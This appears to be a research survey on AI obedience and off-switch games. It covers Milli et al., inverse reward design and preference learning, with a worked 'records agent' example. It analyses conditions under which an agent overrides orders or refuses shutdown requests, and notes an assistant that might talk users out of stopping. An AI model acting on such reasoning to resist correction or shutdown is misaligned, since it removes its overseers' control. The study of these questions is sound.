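In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot's obedience changes when it has to learn about preferences from the same orders it is deciding whether to follow. Three of the four had worked on the off-switch game, which treats the robot's uncertainty in the abstract.

In Milli and colleagues' supervision model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot sees the order but is free to choose any action. The reward is $R(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $f$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as speed and completeness, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. Only the human knows $\theta$, which never changes. The human's order depends on $\theta$ and the current state, while the robot can use the whole history of states and orders. For most of the analysis, they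 assume that the robot's actions don't affect later states, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

They compare a blindly obedient robot, which follows every order, with robots that estimate θ from the orders so far and take the best action for that estimate. A robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the human ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects from its own action $a_n$ over the order $o_n$:

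$$A_n = E[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

The difference is zero whenever the robot does as it was told, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the posterior mean of θ and that its autonomy advantage is never negative. Because the reward is a sum weighted by θ, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the mean weights. The robot can always choose the ordered action, so the option with the highest expected reward is at least as good in expectation as obeying.

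This robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. The order is best under every remaining θ, so it is best on average and the robot follows it. If the human makes mistakes, the robot still assigns some probability to values of θ under which the order is wrong. Once it has seen enough orders, it can tell that some of them were probably mistakes.

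Obedience therefore falls as the robot learns. The first order is most of the robot's evidence and usually moves the estimate far enough that the robot agrees with the order, while the thousandth barely moves it. Milli and colleagues prove that if the estimate converges on the true θ, obedience converges on the proportion of orders that are optimal. If an operator gives the best order 80% of the time, the robot eventually follows that 80% and overrules the rest. Its autonomy advantage converges on the whole gap in value between the operator's orders and optimal ones, so the robot gains more from autonomy in the long run when the human is error-prone. That gain also takes longer to reach, because an error-prone human's orders are noisier evidence.

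This is a good argument against making blind obedience the permanent goal, provided the robot's model is right. The proven advantage is an average over the robot's own prior, for a human who behaves as the robot assumes. The theorem gives no guarantee for a person whose preferences the robot never considered.

### Which estimate to act on

Computing the posterior mean can take a great deal of computation in complex environments, so Milli and colleagues also consider estimates that need less. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring the prior. The maximum a posteriori estimate is the θ with the highest posterior probability. All three estimates converge on the true θ under suitable conditions, so the choice between them matters mainly at the start, when mistakes about whether to obey may be most dangerous.

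In the folder example, suppose the agent knows that 90% of companies value speed, and its first order is for a careful copy. The posterior probability that the company values speed is still 73%, so an agent using the posterior mean copies quickly. An agent using maximum likelihood ignores the 90% prior and compares only how likely the order is under each hypothesis. A careful order has a probability of 88% if the company values accuracy and 27% if it values speed, so this agent complies. If the prior is right, the company gets 0.4 points less on average when the agent complies than when it copies quickly.

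Milli and colleagues prove that when the human is noisily rational, a robot that infers preferences by maximum likelihood follows the first order whenever any other inferring robot would. It disobeys only if no preference weights θ could make the order the best action. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The third action is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less than zero. No weights make the middle action the single best one, so an inferring robot won't follow an order to take it. The theorem requires a limit on the size of θ, because otherwise larger weights always make the order more probable and there is no maximum. Robots that use the posterior mean or the maximum a posteriori estimate have no such guarantee, since a strong prior can outweigh the order.

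Maximum likelihood also protects the robot from misjudging β, the amount of noise in people's orders. In the noisily rational model, θ appears only as θ/β, so doubling β doubles the estimate of θ and leaves the ranking of actions the same. With the posterior mean, an error in β can change the ranking, because a higher β gives the orders less weight relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood's robustness to this error may help explain why Maximum Entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method equivalent to maximum likelihood with β = 1, works well in practice.

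Milli and colleagues simulated the maximum likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew the weights in θ from a standard normal distribution for each run, and drew new features for every action from the same distribution at each step. The robot earned more reward than a blindly obedient one and approached the maximum autonomy advantage, while its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. With noisier humans, its advantage grew more slowly at first but ended up larger. Because the simulated humans were programmed to be noisily rational, the simulations check the theory and show how quickly the predicted effects appear, but they don't test whether real people's orders are this informative. Milli and colleagues write that humans are not truly noisily rational.

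### Missing and superfluous features

The robot may also be wrong about which features matter. Milli and colleagues varied the number of features in the robot's model while keeping the human's preferences the same. A robot with superfluous features was more obedient than one with the correct model and still converged on the maximum autonomy advantage. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative, which they call "the rebellion regret".

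Suppose the operator tells the records agent to leave certain folders where they are because a court case requires it. If the agent's features cover only speed, cost and completeness, it can't find a good reason for the order and treats it as a mistake. An agent with an irrelevant extra feature, such as the folder's age, may explain the order by that feature and comply. Its explanation is wrong, but it does what the company wants. Extra features give the agent more possible explanations for an order, and it needs more orders to rule out the wrong ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

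They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it computes the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action based on that estimate. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model can't account for what the human wants. If the agreement rate is well below 100%, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimates. In simulation, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and did as well when none were.

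The test can often fail to detect that the model is missing a consideration. If the missing consideration affects one order in fifty, there is an 82% chance that it affects none of the first ten. The test also detects only orders that no feature weights could justify, and when a model has many features, some weights can justify almost any order. With ten actions and nine random features, there are always weights that make any given action the best, so in the simulated setting the test can't detect that one of ten features is missing. It works better when many features are missing.

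Another option is to mix the two policies, so that the robot obeys outright with a probability that gradually falls to zero. This delays disobedience but doesn't change the policy the robot eventually follows. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. Carey replied that obedience to shutdown shouldn't depend on so much of the model being right.

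### Learning first, then deciding whether to defer

Milli and colleagues' robot always receives the order before it acts, whereas the robot in the off-switch game must first decide whether to let the human decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* combines this decision with learning. In a signalling game, one player with private information sends a message, and another player acts on it. Here the message is a set of choices the human has made between options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers to the human.

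In one example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto, on a scale from 1 to 9. It starts with a Gaussian process, a prior over utility functions in which similar amounts of butter tend to have similar utilities. The person then states preferences, such as 6.5 over 3.5 and 7 over 5. After 30 comparisons, the robot's average estimate produces the same preferences as the person's real utility function. The two functions still differ, because error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. To decide whether to defer, the robot also needs to know how much better one option is than another. When the comparisons are error-free, that information has to come from the prior.

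Let $m$ be the robot's mean estimate of how much better the new option is than the status quo, and $s$ the standard deviation of that estimate. A boundedly rational human compares the options with an independent random error of standard deviation σ on each. The payoffs in the paper then simplify to

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{T}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{T}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{T}\right), \qquad T = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

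where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability that it falls below a given value. The two terms play the same roles as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 2.

Suppose $m$ and σ are both 1. If $s$ is 2, Δ is about 0.26 and the robot defers. If further comparisons reduce $s$ to 1 without changing the mean or the human's reliability, Δ falls to about −0.09 and the robot acts without asking.

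As in the off-switch game, an uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational human, and a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a boundedly rational one. Here, though, the robot's uncertainty comes from a learning method that someone could run in practice.

The paper also compares approximate versions of that method in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single most probable utility function never deferred, as the theory predicts. Three methods that approximated the whole posterior made broadly similar decisions, and all of them sometimes deferred. The paper advises against using models that give only a best guess, such as standard neural networks.

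A robot can be very obedient to the orders it hears and still have no incentive to keep listening. The most obedient robot studied by Milli and colleagues keeps only a single estimate of human preferences, the maximum likelihood estimate. It follows a first order because hearing the order changes that estimate. Before hearing the order, it would expect no benefit from asking, because it takes no account of the possibility that its estimate is wrong. Its obedience therefore doesn't conflict with the idea that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to listen.

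If asking the human carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences acts on its own, even when the human is rational. The paper advises people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending them messages.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the model to the choice of what to propose. A robot can choose the proposal with the largest expected improvement, the one the human is most likely to approve, or one whose benefit the human can recognise despite errors. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many rounds of interaction, from which companies that charge by use profit. If the human is rational and the robot knows their preferences exactly, a robot using this strategy may propose any improvement, however small, since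 the human would approve them all.

### Options that people can't rank

Everything so far assumes that people could rank any two options if they made no mistakes, but sometimes they can't. Continuing a job may save the company money but breach its policy on keeping records, and the operator may have no fixed rate at which to trade one for the other. Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person's preferences with two utility functions, and treat one option as better than another only if it is better on both.

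If the operator has to choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues assume that they weigh the two considerations slightly differently each time. Suppose continuing is better by 4 on cost and worse by 3 on policy. The operator then prefers to continue whenever the weight on cost is above 3/7. If that weight averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, the operator continues about 76% of the time and stops about 24%. A robot that assumes a single utility function will wrongly count those stops as mistakes. If continuing were better on both considerations, the operator would choose it every time.

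Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices make a fully rational person look boundedly rational, and that the person's choices look noisier the more the two considerations conflict. A robot with no uncertainty will then avoid this person's supervision because of apparent errors created by the data collection. They argue that the preference data behind today's language models generally has this flaw, because annotators must pick one of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

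Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options and having the robot learn several utility functions. If the human is rational, no other choice then beats deferring under every one of these functions. This result is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where an uncertain robot does best by deferring. Deferring and acting may also be incomparable, in which case the robot remains undecided and takes no action. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often in this setting, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

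A person may also be unable to tell two options apart because the options' values are too close. In the signalling-game paper, this person can select both, and the payoff of deferring is a pair of values, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. A cautious robot defers only if the lower value is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more permissive robot requires this only of the higher value. A robot that knows the person's utilities exactly still has no reason to ask when the options are this close.

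People want a system to stop when they tell it to and to keep running otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if a data set records people's choices about shutdown but leaves out the instructions, the system learns whichever preference is more common. If most of the choices favour staying on, it learns to prefer staying on, even after a request to stop.

### How a clean record makes the agent refuse

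The records agent has to estimate the probability $p$ that its current job is harmful. Suppose it has finished $n$ earlier jobs without complaint, and assume for now that every job without a complaint was harmless. Its candidates are all the possible harm rates $h$ from 0 to 1, and it starts by treating each as equally likely. If the rate is $h$, the probability of $n$ harmless jobs in a row is $(1-h)^n$. Updating on the record and taking the average rate gives the probability that the next job is harmful:

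$$p = \frac{\int_0^1 h(1-h)^n\,dh}{\int_0^1 (1-h)^n\,dh} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* gives the general form, $(S+1)/(T+2)$ for an event that has happened $S$ times in $T$ trials.

The agent gains by deferring only if $p$ is above 1/55. Its estimate of $p$ is exactly 1/55 after 53 clean jobs and 1/56 after 54, so it would refuse a shutdown request from the 54th clean job on.

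| Clean jobs | Estimated probability of harm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.25 |
| 8 | 10% | 2.25 |
| 28 | 3.3% | 0.42 |
| 53 | 1.82% | 0 |
| 54 | 1.79% | −0.01 |
| 98 | 1% | −0.23 |

The record has this effect because it lowers the estimated harm rate without changing how often the operator stops harmless jobs. The operator is as good at spotting harm as on the first day, but harm is now so rare that needless stops lose more points than justified ones save. At first, refusing gains the agent less than a hundredth of a point per job. However long the record gets, the gain never exceeds half a point, while ignoring a justified request loses 30 points.

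The number of clean jobs the agent needs before it refuses shutdown depends on the operator. With the nervous operator, who stops half of all harmless jobs, it refuses from the fifth clean job on. With the operator unchanged, but a harmful job losing 60 points instead of 30, it defers until the 108th. With both unchanged, a single known harmful job doubles the estimated chance of harm to 2/(n+2) after n jobs, so the agent defers until it has done 109 jobs in all.

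The uniform prior is also open to question. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that it gives too little weight to very low rates, since many processes produce an event only in rare edge cases. A prior with more weight near zero would usually make the agent refuse sooner. A more cautious designer could use an upper bound on the rate instead of the average. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the "rule of three", which says that after $n$ trials without the event, $3/n$ is approximately a 95% upper bound on the rate. That bound stays above 1/55 until the agent has done 165 clean jobs. But an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to use the bound, because the value of deferring on the current job depends only on the average rate.

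Engineers who assess safety-critical systems have the same difficulty with clean records. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that catastrophic failures are so rare that an assessor will in effect collect only good news, which can only raise confidence. It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. The method must be applied with care, because a prior that is conservative for one set of data or one claim may not be for another, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

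A long record can also contain less evidence than it seems to. If the 54 jobs were nine near-identical copies of each of six jobs, they might count as only six independent trials, and the estimate for a new kind of job would be 1/8. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when earlier runs may be correlated, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as the clean record grows. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed. If people complain about only 90% of harmful jobs, the agent should keep deferring until the 60th clean job, and if they complain about half, until roughly the 110th. When it is unclear which failures occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends using the lowest confidence that any possible history would support.

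The off switch can make an agent's record look better than it should. Suppose 10% of jobs are harmful, and the operator stops 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 1.2% of finished jobs are then harmful, so 54 finished jobs in a row have a 53% chance of all being harmless. The operator would typically have stopped about eight others in that time. An agent that leaves the stopped jobs out of its record will estimate the probability of harm at 1/56 and refuse the next shutdown request, even though deferring is worth 2.25 points per job at the true 10% rate.

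## Inferring preferences from other kinds of data

An agent that learns only from orders and corrections learns nothing between them. People also reveal what they want when they demonstrate a task, compare two results, write instructions, define an objective or keep their surroundings in a certain state. Any of this evidence can change the records agent's estimate of how likely its job is to be harmful, and so can change whether the agent gains by leaving its off switch working.

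### Feedback as a choice between options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one model for all these kinds of evidence. The model treats each piece of feedback as a choice, even if the person never thought of it as one. The designer has to supply the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function, which maps each option to the behaviour it leads to. Someone who compares two routes chooses between two options, while someone who demonstrates a route implicitly chooses it over every other route they could have shown. The sentence "avoid the rug" has no reward of its own, so the grounding function maps it to all the routes that stay off the rug, and its reward is the average of theirs.

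The person is noisily rational, as in the off-switch game. If the set of options is $C$ and option $c$ leads to the behaviour $\psi(c)$, a person with reward function $r$ chooses it with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{r(\psi(c))/\beta}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{r(\psi(c'))/\beta}}$$

A higher β again means more noise, although Jeon and colleagues use the symbol for the inverse. They derive the formula by assuming that people's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average, and that the designer knows nothing else about how people choose. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over reward functions.

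A designer can treat switching a robot off as evidence about the person's preferences by comparing it with the alternative, which is to do nothing. If the person does nothing, the robot follows its planned route, and if they press the switch, it stops and stays where it is for the rest of the time. If continuing is worth $U$ more than staying put, the person presses the switch with probability $1/(1+e^{U/\beta})$, which is the same formula as in the off-switch game. The robot can therefore obey the press and also infer from it that its plan, like other plans that share the same features, was probably worse than standing still.

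The agent's conclusion depends on which options the designer lists for the person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. A stop halfway through is then evidence that the first half was worth doing and the second half isn't, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' version it is evidence only about the second half. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's whole planned route. If an operator notices a fault an hour late, an agent using their model would wrongly conclude that the hour of faulty work was fine.

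### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the different kinds of feedback with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug on it. From one demonstration that goes around the rug, the robot learns that reaching the goal is good and that walking on the rug or dirtying it is bad. From a comparison of two routes, it learns about the rug but nothing about the goal, because both routes reach the goal.

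The same limit applies to shutdown. If every demonstration runs to the end of the job and every comparison is between two finished jobs, the agent learns how to do the job but very little about when to abandon it. Comparisons are easier to fix than demonstrations, because a designer can ask the company whether it would rather have a half-moved archive or a complete one with some corrupted files.

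Demonstrations carry an extra risk because the designer has to guess which options the demonstrator had. Suppose an employee always finishes moving a batch because she has no authority to stop. If the agent's model wrongly includes stopping among her options, the agent will treat every finished batch as evidence that she preferred to finish it.

Much of the information in a written instruction comes from what the writer could have written instead. A robot that does nothing obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from the model because each instruction is compared with its alternatives. An instruction to leave out the payroll folder is therefore evidence that the company wants the other folders moved. It is weak evidence against complying with a later shutdown request,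 since the writer chose those words before the job began, without knowing what would go wrong.

Ratings are also easy to misread. Jeon and colleagues model a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, citing experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. Under this model, a complaint about a slow job means that the company expected a faster one, not that it would rather have had no job done.

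### A stated objective as a clue

Designers often write a system's objective directly, and a system with a fixed goal takes that objective literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. It behaves well when she tests it on maps with dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, and her objective gives lava an arbitrary score.

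Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the written objective, $w^*$ the true one and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{E[\text{true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M]}{\beta}\right)$$

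An objective that penalises lava and one that rewards it produce the same behaviour on a map without lava. Alice could have written either, so the robot learns nothing about lava from the one she wrote. It does learn that she prefers dirt to grass, because that preference changed what the robot did in her tests. Similarly, the records agent learns little about files under a court order from an objective that a company wrote with ordinary files in mind.

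Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world by counting how often a robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava if it used inverse reward design, but often went straight through if it took the objective literally. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell and had no indicator for lava, and inverse reward design still helped. All the methods did much worse when the robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as target.

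Uncertainty alone did not keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises expected reward without further learning acts on the average of the possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample objectives from the posterior and choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward. This makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises too, such as a large pot of gold. Its behaviour also depends on where zero reward is set. If standing still scores zero under every objective, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them.

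For the records agent, that rule would make shutdown the default, but erratically, because the decision would depend largely on how many samples the agent drew. With a 1% probability of harm, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one in which the job is harmful. An off switch makes better use of the same uncertainty, because the agent can keep working while a person watches for harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, but they did not test questions or shutdown.

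### The state in which people have left things

A robot can also infer people's preferences from the state of a room, without seeing anyone act in it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot told to go to a door, with a vase in the way. Someone who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now, so the unbroken vase suggests that people want it intact. For each candidate reward function, their algorithm works out how a noisily rational person would have acted before the robot arrived, and how likely those actions were to leave the room as the robot found it. It then picks the reward function that best explains the room, taking the prior into account, and adds it to the stated objective.

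Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two methods that only penalise change. All three kept the vase intact. In another environment, a toy train had run down one of its two batteries, and the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. The algorithm inferred that someone wanted the train running and supplied the remaining battery, while the other methods treated using the battery as damage. In a third environment, the robot had no stated task but found two apples in a basket and began harvesting apples.

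The method failed when the vase was somewhere the person would never have walked. The robot broke it, because an intact vase there was no evidence that the person cared about it. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the possible starting points would have led the person past it. If the robot overestimates how long the person had been acting, it still learns what to leave alone but gets worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in apples.

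Shah and colleagues note that a reward function inferred this way usually favours keeping things as they are. That could support shutting down before a job begins, when the company's archive is still as its staff arranged it. It gives much less support for stopping halfway, because the agent itself left the archive half-moved. The off switch might be more useful evidence. If the staff test it every month, they presumably want it to work, although Shah and colleagues didn't try this case. They also question whether a robot should act on inferred tasks at all, because it might do those instead of what it was told to do.

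### Choosing shutdown over a correction

People who can switch a system off can often correct it instead, and the choice between the two is informative. Suppose the records agent's operator can let it carry on, tell it to skip a folder, or shut it down. The job may be harmless, it may have a fault in that one folder, or it may be harmful throughout. With β = 10, the operator shuts the agent down with these probabilities:

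| The job | Value of carrying on | Value of correcting | Shutdown if the operator can't correct | Shutdown if the operator can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +10 | +8 | 27% | 17% |
| One faulty folder | −30 | +8 | 95% | 31% |
| Harmful throughout | −30 | −25 | 95% | 88% |

If the operator can intervene only by shutting the agent down, a shutdown doesn't help the agent tell whether one folder is faulty or the whole job is harmful. If the operator could have corrected the agent instead, shutdown is 2.9 times as likely when the whole job is harmful as when one folder is faulty, so the agent should doubt that skipping the folder would be enough.

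Jeon and colleagues call a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give the meta-choice. They model the person as first choosing the kind of feedback and then giving it, with a separate noise level for each stage. In their experiment, a simulated person watches a robot cross a grid towards a goal and can correct its route or switch it off. Switching off is best in one layout, where every available correction leads through lava, and a correction is best in another. Jeon and colleagues compared a robot that learned only from the feedback it received with one that also considered the kind of feedback the person did not choose.

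A shutdown made the second robot more certain that lava was bad, and a correction made it more certain that the goal was important. It also chose better routes in new environments. Its advantage grew as the simulated person chose the kind of feedback more carefully, and disappeared when that choice was random. The switch always worked, so the experiment tested what a robot can learn from shutdown but did not test whether it would accept shutdown.

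Jeon and colleagues also gave the robot wrong assumptions about how carefully people choose which kind of feedback to give. When the person chose at random but the robot assumed a careful choice, the robot's beliefs were badly wrong and it chose worse routes. Its beliefs suffered much less when the person chose at least moderately carefully. They advise dropping the assumption of a careful choice for people who choose poorly.

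Shutdown gives a particular reason for caution here. In the example above, a correction is about five times as likely if the job is harmless as if it is harmful throughout. So if an operator kept correcting the agent because nobody had explained the off switch, the corrections would make the agent more confident that the job should go on.

### Combining several sources

To combine pieces of evidence, the agent multiplies their likelihood ratios. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the pieces are independent once the reward function is fixed. The agent also needs to know how noisy each piece is.

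Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when a robot misjudges how noisy human feedback is. Most earlier work used one fixed noise level for every kind of feedback, although a demonstration can be much harder to give than an answer to a comparison. In their experiments, simulated people gave feedback for reward functions the robot already knew, so that it could estimate how often they made mistakes. In grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions, a robot that estimated the noise levels learned about as well as one that knew the true levels. A robot that used the usual default noise level did much worse when people were noisy.

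Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons. Estimating the noise helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. They tested emergency stops only in simulation. In other simulations, estimating the noise partly corrected for people who were short-sighted or fixated on extreme outcomes, but not for people who were too optimistic.

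Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, however much noise the robot assumes. If they make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially with the reliability the robot attributes to them. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming more noise when in doubt.

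Suppose the records agent starts with a 10% probability of harm and sees a knowledgeable employee move a similar batch by hand instead of leaving it. With β = 10, employees would move 73% of harmless batches and 5% of harmful ones. The probability of harm then falls to 0.7%, and because deferring is the better choice only above 1.8%, the agent would override a shutdown request. With β = 30, employees would move 58% of harmless batches and 27% of harmful ones, so the probability of harm falls only to 4.9% and the agent defers. If the agent assumes β is 10 when it is actually 30, it overrides the operator and loses the company 0.84 points on average. Assuming 30 when β is actually 10 makes it defer needlessly, which loses only 0.30 points.

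This advice doesn't carry over to the shutdown decision. An agent that assumes more noise in the employee's demonstration becomes less sure that its job is harmless, and so more willing to defer. But if it assumes more noise in the operator's use of the off switch, it becomes less willing to defer, as it did with the nervous operator. A designer who raises a single noise level for everything gets both effects, which may cancel out.

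Noise also affects which kind of data is worth asking for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became better for fine-tuning, but their test assumed that people made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy enough, even if they are equally noisy in both. A careless person has so many possible demonstrations to choose from that they will often give one that is useless as evidence.

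### Conflicts and double counting

Sources can contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that uses her statements confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that uses her behavior confidently infers that she prefers cake, so at least one has a wrong model of her. If a robot multiplies the likelihoods from both sources, every candidate reward function gets a very low score from one source or the other. The posterior then favors whichever candidate is slightly less implausible, and can still assign it a high probability.

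When sources of information about a person's preferences conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend considering a wider range of reward functions, including those each source supports and the compromises between them. For example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. An assistant that gives price and time equal weight would book the five-hour flight, which neither her request nor her past bookings favour. The researchers think the assistant should consider that she might want any of the four flights and ask her before booking.

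They want an agent to keep its options open until it knows more. It can start on a plan with large effects but should pause before any step that would make one of the plausible goals unreachable. The records agent could copy files while its evidence conflicts, and wait for the operator before deleting the originals. However, a method that relies on the points where its sources agree will repeat any mistake they share.

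Sources that agree can also mislead the agent if one depends on the other. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate objective for each environment and combine them. They assume that the designer bases each objective only on the true goal and that objective's environment. If the designer instead copies an earlier objective and changes one number, the robot counts much of the same evidence twice.

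Suppose the records agent again starts with a 10% probability of harm. The company's written instructions describe the files as safe to move, and an employee confirms it. Each piece of evidence would appear for 90% of harmless jobs and 30% of harmful ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two are independent, the odds that the job is harmless rise from 9:1 to 81:1. The probability of harm falls to 1.2%, and the agent overrides the operator.

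If the employee just read the instructions, the second answer adds no information. The odds are then only 27 to 1, the probability of harm is 3.6%, and deferring gains the company 0.48 points on average. Deferring is better whenever the chance that the employee copied the answer is more than about 23%.

### Assistance games at scale

*AssistanceZero* shows that a system can infer preferences and act on them when the number of possible goals is enormous. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The method adapts AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the finished house and the person's next action, so the search can plan without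 knowing the goal.

Training the assistant required a simulated person. Models that only maximised reward built houses much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Working alone, this simulated person needed 245 block actions per house. With the AssistanceZero assistant it needed 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% of the house and reduced the count by only four actions.

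Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several noticed that the assistant learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others that were wrong for the same reason.

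This game doesn't test shutdown, because players can only wait, move, place a block or break one, and neither can switch the other off. In one training variant that is still relevant, the researchers rewarded an earlier assistant only for its own blocks, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting.

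*AssistanceZero* also proposes, but does not test, a similar game for language models, which would have to infer what a user wants from the conversation. Standard training from human ratings compares conversations that differ only in the last reply, so a model has little incentive to ask a question whose answer would help later. In the proposed game, each message is a move. One language model plays a user with a written task, and another judges whether the task is complete when the user ends the conversation. An assistant trained this way should have an incentive to ask what the user means. But if the written task stays fixed, stopping halfway counts as a failure even when the user has changed their mind, so the assistant also has an incentive to talk them out of stopping. To avoid this, the designers would have to include users who really do want to stop.

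## Interpreting the shutdown request

Before anyone asks it to stop, the agent uses everything it has learned about people's preferences to estimate harm. A shutdown request then changes that estimate. The size of the change depends on how much more often people ask for shutdown when something is wrong than when nothing is.

### How strong the evidence is

The records agent's operator asks for shutdown in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones, so a request has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of harm. If the agent initially put the probability of harm at 10%, the request raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The expected value of continuing is now 10 × 1/3 − 30 × 2/3 ≈ −16.7, so the agent should stop. If the operator instead lets the job continue, the probability of harm falls from 10% to 1.2%.

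Continuing is better than stopping when the probability of harm is below 25%. A shutdown request pushes the agent's estimate past 25% if it started above 1/55. The agent also gains by leaving its off switch working when its initial estimate is above 1/55. The threshold is the same in both cases because deferring changes the outcome only when the operator asks for shutdown. A request from the nervous operator, who stops half of all harmless jobs, has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. It would raise the estimate from 10% to 17%, so the agent would continue.

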